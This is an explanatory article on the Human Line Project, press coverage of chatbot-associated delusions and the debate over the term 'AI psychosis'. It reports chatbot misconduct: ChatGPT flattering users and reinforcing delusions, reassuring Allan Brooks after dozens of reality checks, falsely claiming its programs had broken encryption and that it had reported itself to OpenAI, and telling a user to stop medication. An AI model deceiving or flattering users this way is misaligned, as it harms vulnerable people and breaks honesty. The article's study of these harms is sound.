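# The Human Line Project and media reporting on "AI psychosis"

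## The Human Line Project and the meaning of psychosis

The Human Line Project is a Canadian support and advocacy group for people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with AI chatbots, and for their families. Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Trois-Rivières, Quebec, founded it in 2025 after a relative went through such an episode. Reporters turned to the group because it had collected hundreds of accounts and could introduce them to people willing to talk.

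The press calls these episodes "AI psychosis". Members of the group usually say "spiral", meaning an episode in which a user and a chatbot build up a delusion over many messages. Neither term is a recognised diagnosis. A more neutral phrase is "chatbot-associated delusions", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused them.

### Psychosis, delusion and delusional disorder

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It is a syndrome, a group of symptoms that occurs in several disorders, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies the early stages of psychosis, lists four kinds of symptom, any one of which is enough to count as psychosis: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour.

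A delusion is a belief that is both false and fixed, meaning that it does not yield to contrary evidence. Girgis places every belief on a spectrum of conviction from 1 to 100% and calls it a delusion only at 100%. Clinicians in his field use a scale from 0 to 6, on which 1 or 2 is typical, 3 to 5 is "attenuated" (a problem, but the person still has some doubt) and 6 is fully delusional. Most people hold a few ideas that would score above 0. By this standard, a user who keeps asking the chatbot whether any of this is real does not yet have a delusion, however strange the idea.

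Delusional disorder is the diagnosis for people whose illness consists almost entirely of delusions. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, requires one or more delusions lasting at least a month in someone who has never met the main criteria for schizophrenia. Any hallucinations are minor and fit the theme of the delusion. Apart from the delusion's effects, the person functions fairly normally.

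A person can have a delusion, which is a psychotic symptom, without hallucinations or disorganised thought. For example, a bookkeeper might be certain that her employer has put her under surveillance. She hears no voices, speaks clearly, does the payroll without mistakes and can explain her reasoning. But she treats a van outside her house as proof that she is being watched, and an empty street as proof that the watchers have become more careful. Readers who picture psychosis as hearing voices may not recognise it in her, and many of the people in the chatbot stories were just as articulate.

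Girgis also holds that a delusion at full conviction is irreversible and that medication can only manage it. This is at odds with the DSM-5, which includes a diagnosis, brief psychotic disorder, for people who recover completely within a month. It is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of members of Brisson's group who say they believed completely and then stopped, unless they had kept a little doubt all along.

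### How agreement strengthens a false belief

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its replies less accurate. Much of it comes from training, because developers adjust a language model towards replies that people like, and people like agreement. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, makes a harsher claim in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, saying that companies trained the models to be sycophantic so that users would come back.

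One flattering reply does little harm, but hundreds can, because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. Suppose a user suggests an idea that he half believes, and the chatbot calls it promising. If he then offers a bolder version, the next reply builds on both the idea and the earlier praise. With each reply, the user feels that he has had another independent opinion, even though no new evidence has come in.

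Girgis describes the effect as a rise in conviction, perhaps from 20% to 30% or from 99% to 100%. He thinks the chatbot reinforces an unusual idea the person already has rather than planting it. He compares this to the rabbit holes people fell into when searching the web, but thinks chatbots have a stronger pull because they answer quickly and much as a person would.

*AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer republished by the Pulitzer Center, summarises a common path that Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found in such cases. People start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, move on to personal or philosophical subjects, and then get caught in a loop of validation. Ordinary safeguards can miss this because they look for a moment of acute crisis, and no single message may contain one. John Torous,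 who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS News that many of the bad outcomes followed prolonged use, with thousands of messages. He said the safeguards may begin to fail in conversations of that length.

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The company admitted in May that the model had become "noticeably more sycophantic". Besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which OpenAI had not caught before release. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, thinks the company could have caught the problem. He testified to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*,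 2026) that OpenAI did not test for it, although suitable tests existed and he had run them himself for less than a dollar.

The late April update to ChatGPT cannot explain how the case of Brisson's relative started, because he was already in hospital in March, weeks before it came out. It is also a poor explanation for the case of Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose story became the most widely reported, because his spiral began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. If sycophancy harmed the two men, it was ChatGPT's everyday sycophancy rather than the extreme version of late April.

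OpenAI's own measurements showed that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with its next main model, GPT-5. The company permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

### How the project began

Brisson told the founding story to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 26 January 2026. His relative, a man in his fifties who Brisson said had no history of mental illness, was using ChatGPT to help write a book. Within six days the man was certain that the chatbot had become conscious. He asked Brisson, the entrepreneur in the family, to help him market it, which led Brisson to read the conversations. Brisson tried to catch the persona out with questions about love and consciousness, but every answer drew his relative further in. The chatbot wrote that the man's family did not believe in him and that only ChatGPT did.

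The relative spent 21 days in a psychiatric hospital. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), a profile in the Canadian business outlet The Logic, quotes from screenshots of what he wrote to the chatbot from the ward. The chatbot replied, "I haven't left you." The screenshots support the family's account of how the chatbot behaved, but they cannot show that it caused the illness. No clinician who treated the man has spoken publicly about the case.

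Brisson looked for help online and found very little. He wrote two questionnaires and sent them to people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. They ask whether the person has lost a job or gone into hospital, whether they believe the AI is conscious, and how their behaviour has changed. According to Patriquin, he sent them to more than 100 people and had ten replies in the first week, six of which described a hospital stay or a death. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, Brisson said he sent about 25 messages in that first week, and gave the same figures for replies and severe outcomes. The two accounts are compatible if he kept sending messages after the first week.

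The startling figure of six out of ten convinced Brisson that he had found something large. It can't be treated as a rate, because he wrote only to people who had already posted about a bad experience, and those with the worst stories had the most reason to answer.

Accounts of the founding date differ too. Patriquin puts the launch at the end of March 2025, while the relative was still in hospital, and CBS News puts it in April. Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, an article for the technology site Futurism, has Brisson founding the organisation "over the summer". Brisson told MPs in January 2026 that he had been building it for eight months, which points to late May. The accounts probably differ because the project had no single beginning. The questionnaires came first, then a Reddit chat among four people, and the organisation formed around them.

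### What the project does

The group chat outgrew Reddit and moved to Discord, a service for text and voice chat. At first the Discord group was easy to join. Several people arrived while still deep in a crisis, posted long messages often written by a chatbot, and argued with other members that their discoveries were real. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before admitting them. New members then write an introduction. Harrison Dupré reports that this step itself helps, because people see how closely their story resembles everyone else's.

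Users and families have separate channels. People who have just come out of a spiral often want to talk through what they believed, and some still speak of the chatbot with reverence. That can be very hard to read for someone going through a divorce over the same kind of belief. But most of the server and one large weekly call are open to both groups. One member told NPR that hearing from the families showed him where he would end up if he did not stop.

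The Hustle's 2026 article *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the Human Line Project holds four online meetings a week, with about 20 people attending each week. Members are on the Discord server around the clock, so someone who feels drawn to the chatbot at three in the morning can write to a person. The moderators make clear that this is peer support, not therapy.

They have most success with people who have already begun to doubt. The subject of the belief also matters. An outsider can sometimes disprove a user's supposed breakthrough in mathematics or physics, but spiritual and conspiratorial beliefs are much harder to test. "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" Brooks asked Harrison Dupré. A few members have relatives who no longer use a chatbot but see confirmation of their beliefs everywhere.

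The other half of the project's work is outreach. Staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for new cases and send out the questionnaires. They refer people to counselling and put those who want it in touch with lawyers, journalists and academics. Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, found his lawyers through the project. According to *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* (Patriquin, 2026), the project also supplied 12 of the 19 participants in a Stanford-led study of chat logs. News stories, lawsuits and studies about the phenomenon may therefore involve some of the same people.

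The project has a small budget. By November 2025 Brisson and the project's vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, had put in $65,000 of their own savings, and they expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. The project then had about 15 employees and volunteers. Brooks was the first employee, hired in September 2025 according to Patriquin and in October according to The Hustle. Brisson later said that the proceeds of his earlier businesses could fund the project for about another year and a half, after which it would need other income.

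### Cases and members

The number of cases the Human Line Project has collected is easy to confuse with the number of members in its support group. Many of the cases come from people who never joined the group, and some members are relatives, moderators, clinicians or researchers. The highest dated case count comes from a BBC report of early May 2026, which The Asia Business Daily relayed in *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*.

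| Date | Cases collected | Support group members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | about two dozen | Harrison Dupré |
| November 2025 | more than 240 | nearly 200 | Patriquin (cases), Harrison Dupré (members) |
| 26 January 2026 | 300 | | Brisson's testimony |
| 16 April 2026 | 376 | | Pulitzer Center |
| Early May 2026 | 414, in 31 countries | | The Asia Business Daily |
| 2026, April or later | more than 400 | over 300 | CBS News |
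| 2026, April or later | | about 400 | The Hustle |

The last two membership figures may come from different months, or one of them may be the case count, which had passed 400 by then.

The project counts cases more loosely than its totals suggest. Brisson told MPs that it had "300 cases of psychosis", with 82 hospitalisations and a dozen deaths (a few sentences later he spoke of "dozens"). Two months earlier, Harrison Dupré had described the collection as claims of harm from delusions and unhealthy chatbot use, ranging from psychological distress to lost money, broken families and death. Many of these would not be psychosis by Girgis's definition or any other. The cases are self-reported. The hospitalisations are the most reliable part of the count because they leave records, but none of the published totals includes how many of them anyone has checked.

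### What Brisson wants

Brisson wants to make AI companies change how their chatbots treat people, and he is documenting the harm to do so. He expects the courts to act first and governments to follow. He spoke in the second hour of the hearing, beside Adler and a campaigner for a ban on superintelligent AI, and most of the questions were about superintelligence. Brisson asked for studies of a model's effects on users before its release, as with a new drug, and for funding for research on the people already affected. He also wanted the public to know that chatbots make things up and tend to give the answer the user hopes for, and he wanted companies to admit what they do not understand about their own systems. Asked how Canada could hold foreign firms responsible, he pointed to the lawsuits in the United States and compared the companies to big tobacco, which he said responded only once it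 began to lose money.

He also told MPs that "this can happen to anyone", not only children or vulnerable people. Girgis disagrees. Asked whether the average person needs to worry, he replied that a user would generally already have a disorder, a predisposition or a strong belief for the chatbot to act on. Brisson can cite his relative and Brooks, neither of whom had a psychiatric history. But a person with no history can still have a risk factor, such as a parent with schizophrenia, and a questionnaire filled in by a worried relative may not reveal it.

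## How the project's cases reached the press

In 2023, almost two years before the press began to report chatbot-associated delusions, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist and researcher at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, asked in a Schizophrenia Bulletin editorial whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases to report, but he argued that a conversation with ChatGPT feels so real that users easily get the impression of a person at the other end while knowing that there is none. He thought that this dissonance might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, and that the obscure inner workings of the software left plenty of room for paranoia.

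### The first reports

The first press stories came mostly from relatives. On 4 May 2025 Rolling Stone published *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, which started from a Reddit thread in which a 27-year-old teacher wrote that her partner thought ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe". According to an extract on the website Mind Matters, the replies contained many similar stories about people who believed they had a sacred mission or had conjured a conscious being out of the software.

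The technology site Futurism followed on 10 June with *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), for which its reporters spoke to relatives and friends of people in crisis. One woman's former husband called ChatGPT "Mama" and posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion. Another woman's sister, who had managed her schizophrenia with medication for years, stopped taking it after the chatbot told her that she did not have the illness. Some families shared screenshots, and Futurism showed conversations to the psychiatrists Girgis and Stanford's Nina Vasan. More accounts arrived during the reporting, and the article included an appeal for others.

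Three days later the New York Times told the story of Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old Manhattan accountant. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice until May, when he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. He later asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he completely believed he could. ChatGPT told him he would not fall, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

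Futurism's second article, on 28 June, was about people who had ended up in psychiatric hospitals or jail. One of them, a man with schizophrenia, had become attached to Microsoft's Copilot rather than ChatGPT.

There is no sign that the Human Line Project supplied a case to any of these four articles. Rolling Stone worked from a public thread, and neither Futurism article mentions the group, which was still small. Futurism kept most of its sources anonymous, so one or two may have been in touch with Brisson, but nothing suggests that he was the source of the story.

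### How "AI psychosis" entered the headlines

The label seems to have come from Reddit, where the teacher had titled her thread "Chatgpt induced psychosis". Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, which summarised the Rolling Stone story for Futurism, carried the phrase "AI-Induced Psychosis" above its headline. A version of the label then appeared in the headline of the 28 June article, *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025). Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who had reviewed details of the cases for Futurism, called the term accurate and said he would emphasise the delusional part.

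The broader term "AI psychosis" took hold in July. On 23 July, Wilkins (2025) still wrote "ChatGPT psychosis" in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes* and credited the phrase to experts, but he linked to a Psychology Today post from that month with "AI psychosis" in its title. Two days later, Bellamy (2025) wrote in *Digital delusions*, on the blog Boing Boing, that there was now a support group for people "suffering from AI Psychosis", though no medical body recognised it as a diagnosis.

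That support group was Brisson's. Bellamy was relaying a Futurism article from the same month, the earliest in which the group clearly supplied a case. Futurism described one of the group's early contacts as a Toronto man in his late forties who had asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe he had made dangerous discoveries and warned American and Canadian security agencies about them. Futurism did not name him, but the details match Allan Brooks's case.

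### Allan Brooks

Times reporters found Brooks without the project's help, through a comment on Reddit, where he had described his experience. Brisson had also found him through his posts there. The Times published Brooks's story on 8 August 2025, and the Indian newspaper DT Next carried it as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The fullest account is *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), in the magazine Toronto Life.

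On 6 May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter and divorced father of three, watched a video about the digits of pi with his youngest son, then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to what mathematics can say about nature. Brooks remarked that it seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, identified that reply as the point where ChatGPT went from being fairly accurate to being flattering. ChatGPT wrote "You've just pierced the veil" within 36 messages of Brooks's first question.

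Brooks had doubts from the first night. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had never finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. He sent screenshots to friends, who were enthusiastic too.

Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory, which the chatbot named "chronoarithmics", that numbers take on new properties over time. Brooks called the chatbot Lawrence, after a running joke that he would one day be rich enough to have a British butler. ChatGPT suggested testing the theory on cryptography, and Brooks paid for a subscription to continue. It first wrote real computer programs. When these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked and that the two of them had broken the encryption that protects payments and private messages.

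After the claimed success, Brooks believed he had a duty to warn people. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, using messages that Lawrence had drafted. One specialist asked for proof and then stopped replying. Lawrence said the lack of replies showed how serious the findings were, and told Brooks that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable". Brooks started checking the street through his curtains for a black van. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and barely eating. His brother thought he was manic and had delusions of grandeur. When Brooks passed this on, Lawrence wrote a long reply that included a section on why Brooks was not manic.

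Brooks stopped believing in the theory on 24 May, when he took it to Gemini, Google's chatbot. He had asked Gemini a leading question about it once before. According to Milton, it replied that if the theory held, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". This time he opened a new chat and asked, as a neutral hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT said that none of it was true.

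Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, and it responded that it had. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and pointed out that ChatGPT had no means of doing this, which OpenAI confirmed. Brooks also wrote to the company, and after several automatic replies, a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement in our systems".

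### What the Times checked

Brooks gave the Times his entire ChatGPT history. The part from 6 May onwards ran to more than 3,000 pages, with 90,000 words from Brooks and over a million from ChatGPT. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to search and summarise the rest, and wrote code to check their figures. They found that Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT had reassured him each time. In an article for a psychiatry podcast, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quote one of these reassurances, which they take from CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster: "This isn't delusion, it's impact trauma."

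The Times also asked Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether the formulas had any merit. Tao was unconvinced by the formulas or the programs meant to prove them, and said they mixed the technical meanings of words with looser ones.

In another check, the reporters gave parts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, at whatever point in the conversation they started. When Brooks had written that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both affirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. The test was small, since the reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages each time, but it helps explain why Gemini could free Brooks from the belief. Gemini could do so because he gave it the whole story at once, in a neutral question, without pages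 of earlier agreement to build on, and not because it was a wiser chatbot than ChatGPT.

Adler's analysis was narrower. Milton reports that Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and praised him as unique in 91%.

All this is strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but much weaker evidence of what was wrong with Brooks. Vasan read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She also thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part, since he had smoked it for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July told the Times that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan had only the transcript, while the therapist met Brooks in person,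 but after the belief had gone.

By Girgis's standard, Brooks's 50 requests for a reality check suggest something short of a delusion, although he told NPR, "I fully believed it." His case, the best documented of "AI psychosis", may not have been psychosis. Headlines rarely reflected this uncertainty. In November a CBC radio programme called its interview with him *How ChatGPT drove this man to psychosis* (2025), a title that treats both the condition and its cause as settled.

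### The lawsuits

In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit in Washington, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California state court. The plaintiffs, who include Brooks, allege that ChatGPT caused delusions, breakdowns and suicides. Patriquin reports that the Human Line Project referred Brooks to Meetali Jain, who runs the non-profit, while Milton reports that Brooks contacted her himself in June. Both accounts could be true, because Brisson had been in touch with Jain since March.

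Brooks is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for harm to his finances, reputation and mental health. He alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to get it to market. According to Milton, the testing took a week, compared with six months for the previous model. Brooks wants damages, warning labels, an independent monitor and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. His lawyers are not charging him up front.

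OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support, and that it works with mental health clinicians to improve the chatbot's replies. In 2024 it had said that it "didn't cut corners" on testing, but that the launch was stressful for its teams. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. The Hustle reported in mid-2026 that Brooks was still waiting for news of his case, so his claims about ChatGPT's design and testing remain allegations.

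### How coverage brought in members

After August 2025 the project moved from the edge of the story to its centre.

| Date | Outlet | Main subjects | The project's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2025 | Rolling Stone | Relatives posting on Reddit | None known |
| 10 and 28 June 2025 | Futurism | Relatives and patients, mostly anonymous | Not named |
| 13 June 2025 | New York Times | Eugene Torres and others | None known |
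| July 2025 | Futurism | The support group | Subject of the article; supplied a case |
| 8 August 2025 | New York Times | Brooks | Mentioned as a support group, not named; did not supply the case |
| Autumn 2025 | CNN | Brooks | Named |
| Late 2025 | Futurism | The support group, Chad Nicholls | Subject of the article; supplied cases |
| January 2026 | NPR | Brooks and other members | Named; supplied cases |
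| March 2026 | Toronto Life | Brooks and other members | Named; supplied cases |
| June 2026 | CBS News | Five people from one support group | Named |

The project's cases reached the press partly because earlier coverage had brought in new members. James, a man in upstate New York who goes by his middle name, had spent $900 on computer equipment to free what he took to be a conscious being from OpenAI. He told NPR that he was a few paragraphs into the Times article about Brooks when he recognised his own story. The article mentioned a support group, which he found and joined. He is now a moderator, and NPR's report is partly about him.

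Chad Nicholls, a 49-year-old software engineer, believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. At the peak, he talked to it from six in the morning until two the next morning. Then he saw Brooks on CNN and was struck by how similar the chatbot's claims to the two men were. He wrote to Brooks, who added him to the group, and Harrison Dupré told his story in Futurism.

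The stories also reached lawyers and legislators. Jain at first knew only of lawsuits involving minors and a different company, Character AI, but she took Brooks on after more reports of delusions appeared over the summer. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, dates from the day the Times story came out. Three months after Brisson addressed MPs, researchers at Stanford (2026) cited Brooks's case in testimony to Canadian policymakers, using the Times article as their source. A reader who saw Brooks's case in all these places could easily mistake it for several different cases.

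In a second editorial, in August 2025, Østergaard reported that users, worried relatives and journalists had been writing to him. Their letters gave him reason to think his 2023 guess had been right, but many of the writers had presumably heard of the phenomenon from the news.

Publicity can therefore increase the number of known cases even if the number of spirals stays the same. But it does not persuade everyone. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that for every email he gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from a person who insists that Brooks was never delusional and had been on to something.

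### Reporters' reliance on the project

The best defence of the reporters is that they covered the cases early and looked at the evidence. Futurism described hospital stays in June 2025. OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania in October, and what Harrison Dupré describes as apparently the first medical case study of new-onset psychosis associated with AI came out in November. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in a later article for the Times, reported that OpenAI was at one stage not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Reporters also had a word-for-word record of how the belief formed, which a psychiatrist taking a history seldom gets.

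Much of the later coverage depends on one advocacy group that wants to change how AI companies behave and refers people to the lawyers suing them. Brooks is the best-known case, a plaintiff and a paid employee of the project, so he has strong incentives to blame ChatGPT rather than cannabis or an undiagnosed illness. Reading one another's introductions helps new members recover, but it may also make their later accounts more alike. A journalist who hears the same story from five members therefore has less confirmation than it seems.

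The objection has limited force for Brooks, because the transcript dates from May 2025, before he had a lawsuit or a job with the project. Some outside evidence also supports other cases. Joe Alary, a member from the Toronto area, spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment for an AI companion that he believed was leading him to a unified theory of physics. Milton reports that Alary's therapist called the police, that Alary was taken to a psychiatric ward, and that programmers he later hired found only meaningless fragments of code.

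The public also learned of the phenomenon from sources other than Brisson. Besides the early articles, seven people complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. One was a mother who reported in March 2025, when Brisson was just beginning to look for cases, that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication.

The reliance matters more for stories based on a relative's memory, with no chat logs or medical records. It can also affect what readers infer about the typical case. BCSS, a schizophrenia society in British Columbia, reports that over 60% of the more than 300 people Brooks has met through his advocacy have higher education. That figure may reflect who is at risk, but it may equally reflect who reads a long newspaper article about Brooks, recognises themselves in it and writes to him.

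## Whether "AI psychosis" is a sound clinical term

The psychiatrists in the early press coverage mostly commented on cases that reporters brought to them, but Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had patients of his own. On 11 August 2025 he wrote on X that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year after losing touch with reality "because of AI". The post, which the magazine Dazed reproduced, opened a long thread on "AI psychosis", a term Sakata put in quotation marks.

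### Sakata's patients

Most of the 12 patients told Sakata themselves that they had used chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). They showed him conversations on their phones and, in one case, a printout. In the other cases, relatives mentioned that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality.

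All 12 patients had severe psychotic symptoms when they were admitted, according to Slow Boring's interview with Sakata, *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*. The interview does not specify how many had hallucinations as well as delusions. Many had risk factors such as mental illness, drug use, pregnancy or an infection. AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary*, a reference work for health reporters, describes them as isolated young and middle-aged adults.

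Sakata grouped the 12 together because they had all recently used chatbots obsessively, so this shared trait can't show that chatbots made them ill. They were a small fraction of his patients, and some might have been hospitalized that year anyway.

In *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, Harrison Dupré reports Sakata's explanation that the brain guesses what is real, checks the guess and then updates its beliefs, and that in psychosis the updating fails. Sakata called chatbots a "hallucinatory mirror" because they tend to reflect a false belief back at someone who needs it corrected.

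He also compared what he saw to folie à deux, an old psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two closely connected people. In his version, two people with early delusions reinforce each other. In an interview for *Canada's psychiatrists urged to screen people at risk of AI 'chatbot psychosis'* (Kirkey, 2026), Lena Palaniyappan, a psychiatrist at McGill University, gives the more usual account, in which one person adopts the other's delusion and it slowly fades once the two live apart. Palaniyappan thinks separation is the best remedy for chatbot users too, though "easy to say, and not so easy to do".

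The comparison to folie à deux captures how each reply can strengthen the belief, but it is less helpful as a guide to recovery. In the classic form, the person who adopted the belief gets better after separation, while the person who had it first usually needs treatment. If Girgis is right that users mostly bring the unusual idea to the chatbot, they resemble the person who had it first, and taking the chatbot away may not be enough.

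Sakata's statements about cause seem to conflict. He began with "because of AI", but later in the thread he called AI "the trigger" and "not the gun", and listed sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes as other factors. He told Slow Boring that "A.I. isn't causing psychosis" but speeds it up and makes it more severe in people already vulnerable. He then compared chatbots to cigarettes, which do not give every smoker lung cancer but raise the risk. The comparison is odd for someone denying a cause, because doctors say that smoking causes lung cancer. He seems to mean that a chatbot is not enough by itself to cause psychosis. That would fit all his statements, but it is a stronger claim than "aggravating factor" suggests, because some of the patients might then have stayed well without the chatbot.

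The headlines mostly left out the qualifications. Harrison Dupré's article included Sakata's warning that a link is not a cause, but its headline described 12 patients as "a Wave of AI Psychosis". Zafar (2025) said in the first sentence of *Beware Of AI-Induced Psychosis, Warns Psychiatrist After Seeing 12 Cases* that the patients at risk were already predisposed, but the headline didn't mention this. The bluntest headline was thegeek.games' *Artificial Intelligence Can Cause Psychosis!*, though that article's first sentence also limits the danger to predisposed people. Slow Boring's headline was the closest to Sakata's view. The headline writers had some excuse, because Sakata himself used the phrase "because of AI" and put the caveats further down his thread.

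### "AI psychosis" as a provisional label

Some clinicians use the term but deny that it names a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), who both work in psychiatry at the University of Montreal, use it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label", meaning an aid to research, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*. *Reports of 'AI psychosis' in patients are emerging*, a later opinion article by Hudon (2026), calls it "emerging shorthand".

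Hudon and Stip apply the stress-vulnerability model, which dates from 1977, to the cases. According to this model, people become psychotic when they are under more stress than they can cope with, and vulnerabilities such as a genetic predisposition or early trauma lower that limit. A chatbot can add to the stress by keeping someone awake and agitated at night. It can also replace friends who would have disagreed with them.

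Hudon and Stip also compare sycophantic chatbots with cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. A therapist gains the patient's trust and uses it to question the belief gently, whereas a sycophantic chatbot gains the same trust but confirms the belief. None of this requires a new disease, and Hudon and Stip do not claim that chatbots cause psychosis.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the term for cases in which sustained chatbot use is associated with new or stronger delusional beliefs, sometimes with unstable mood, changed behaviour and poor judgement. They say the term matches no existing diagnostic category, but keep it as a "provisional label" that clinicians, researchers and the public already use. Their definition allows for cause and effect in either direction, since a person who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more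 and then get worse.

The label is reasonable on practical grounds, because a common name makes reports of these episodes, now scattered across newspapers, court documents and medical journals, easier to find and compare. But readers see the label far more often than the disclaimers, and even careful writers can slip into discussing it as they would a disease. Hudon and Stip, for example, go on to discuss who is "most susceptible to AI psychosis".

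### Narrower names

Other researchers accept that something is happening but think "psychosis" is the wrong word for it. In a Wired article by Robert Hart on 18 September 2025, James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, argued that the case reports are almost entirely about delusions and that there is "no evidence" of AI affecting the other features of psychosis. He called "AI psychosis" a misnomer and proposed "AI delusional disorder". O'Toole (2025) quoted from the article in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

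Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist also at King's, and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of cases they analysed, with clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Olisaeloka and colleagues agree that hallucinations and thought disorder appear much less often than delusions in the available accounts, but they keep the term that MacCabe rejects.

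The pattern may partly reflect how the cases came to light. Many of Morrin's cases came from press reports, and a reporter with a chat log can see what someone believed but not whether they heard voices. Some clinical cases also go beyond delusions. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who arrived with racing ideas and pressured speech, meaning fast talk that is hard to interrupt.

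"Psychosis" would be accurate even if every case consisted only of delusions, because delusions alone are enough to count as psychosis. The manual lists delusional disorder in its chapter on psychotic disorders, so MacCabe's replacement term also names a kind of psychosis. Wired's headline, *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*, was therefore wrong by the standard definition. It also went further than MacCabe, who accepted that some cases may meet the criteria for a psychotic episode.

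His objection is stronger as a point about how people understand the word "psychosis". Someone who associates it with hearing voices and incoherent speech will picture the wrong kind of patient, and may conclude that chatbots can cause all of those symptoms. A name that mentions only delusions would avoid this.

"AI delusional disorder" also has problems. Allan Brooks believed in his theory for less than three weeks, but a diagnosis of delusional disorder requires delusions that last at least a month. Delusions that occur only during a manic episode are classed as part of a mood disorder, and Vasan saw signs of mania in Brooks's transcript. The diagnosis also requires fairly normal functioning, so it does not fit patients who stop eating or sleeping.

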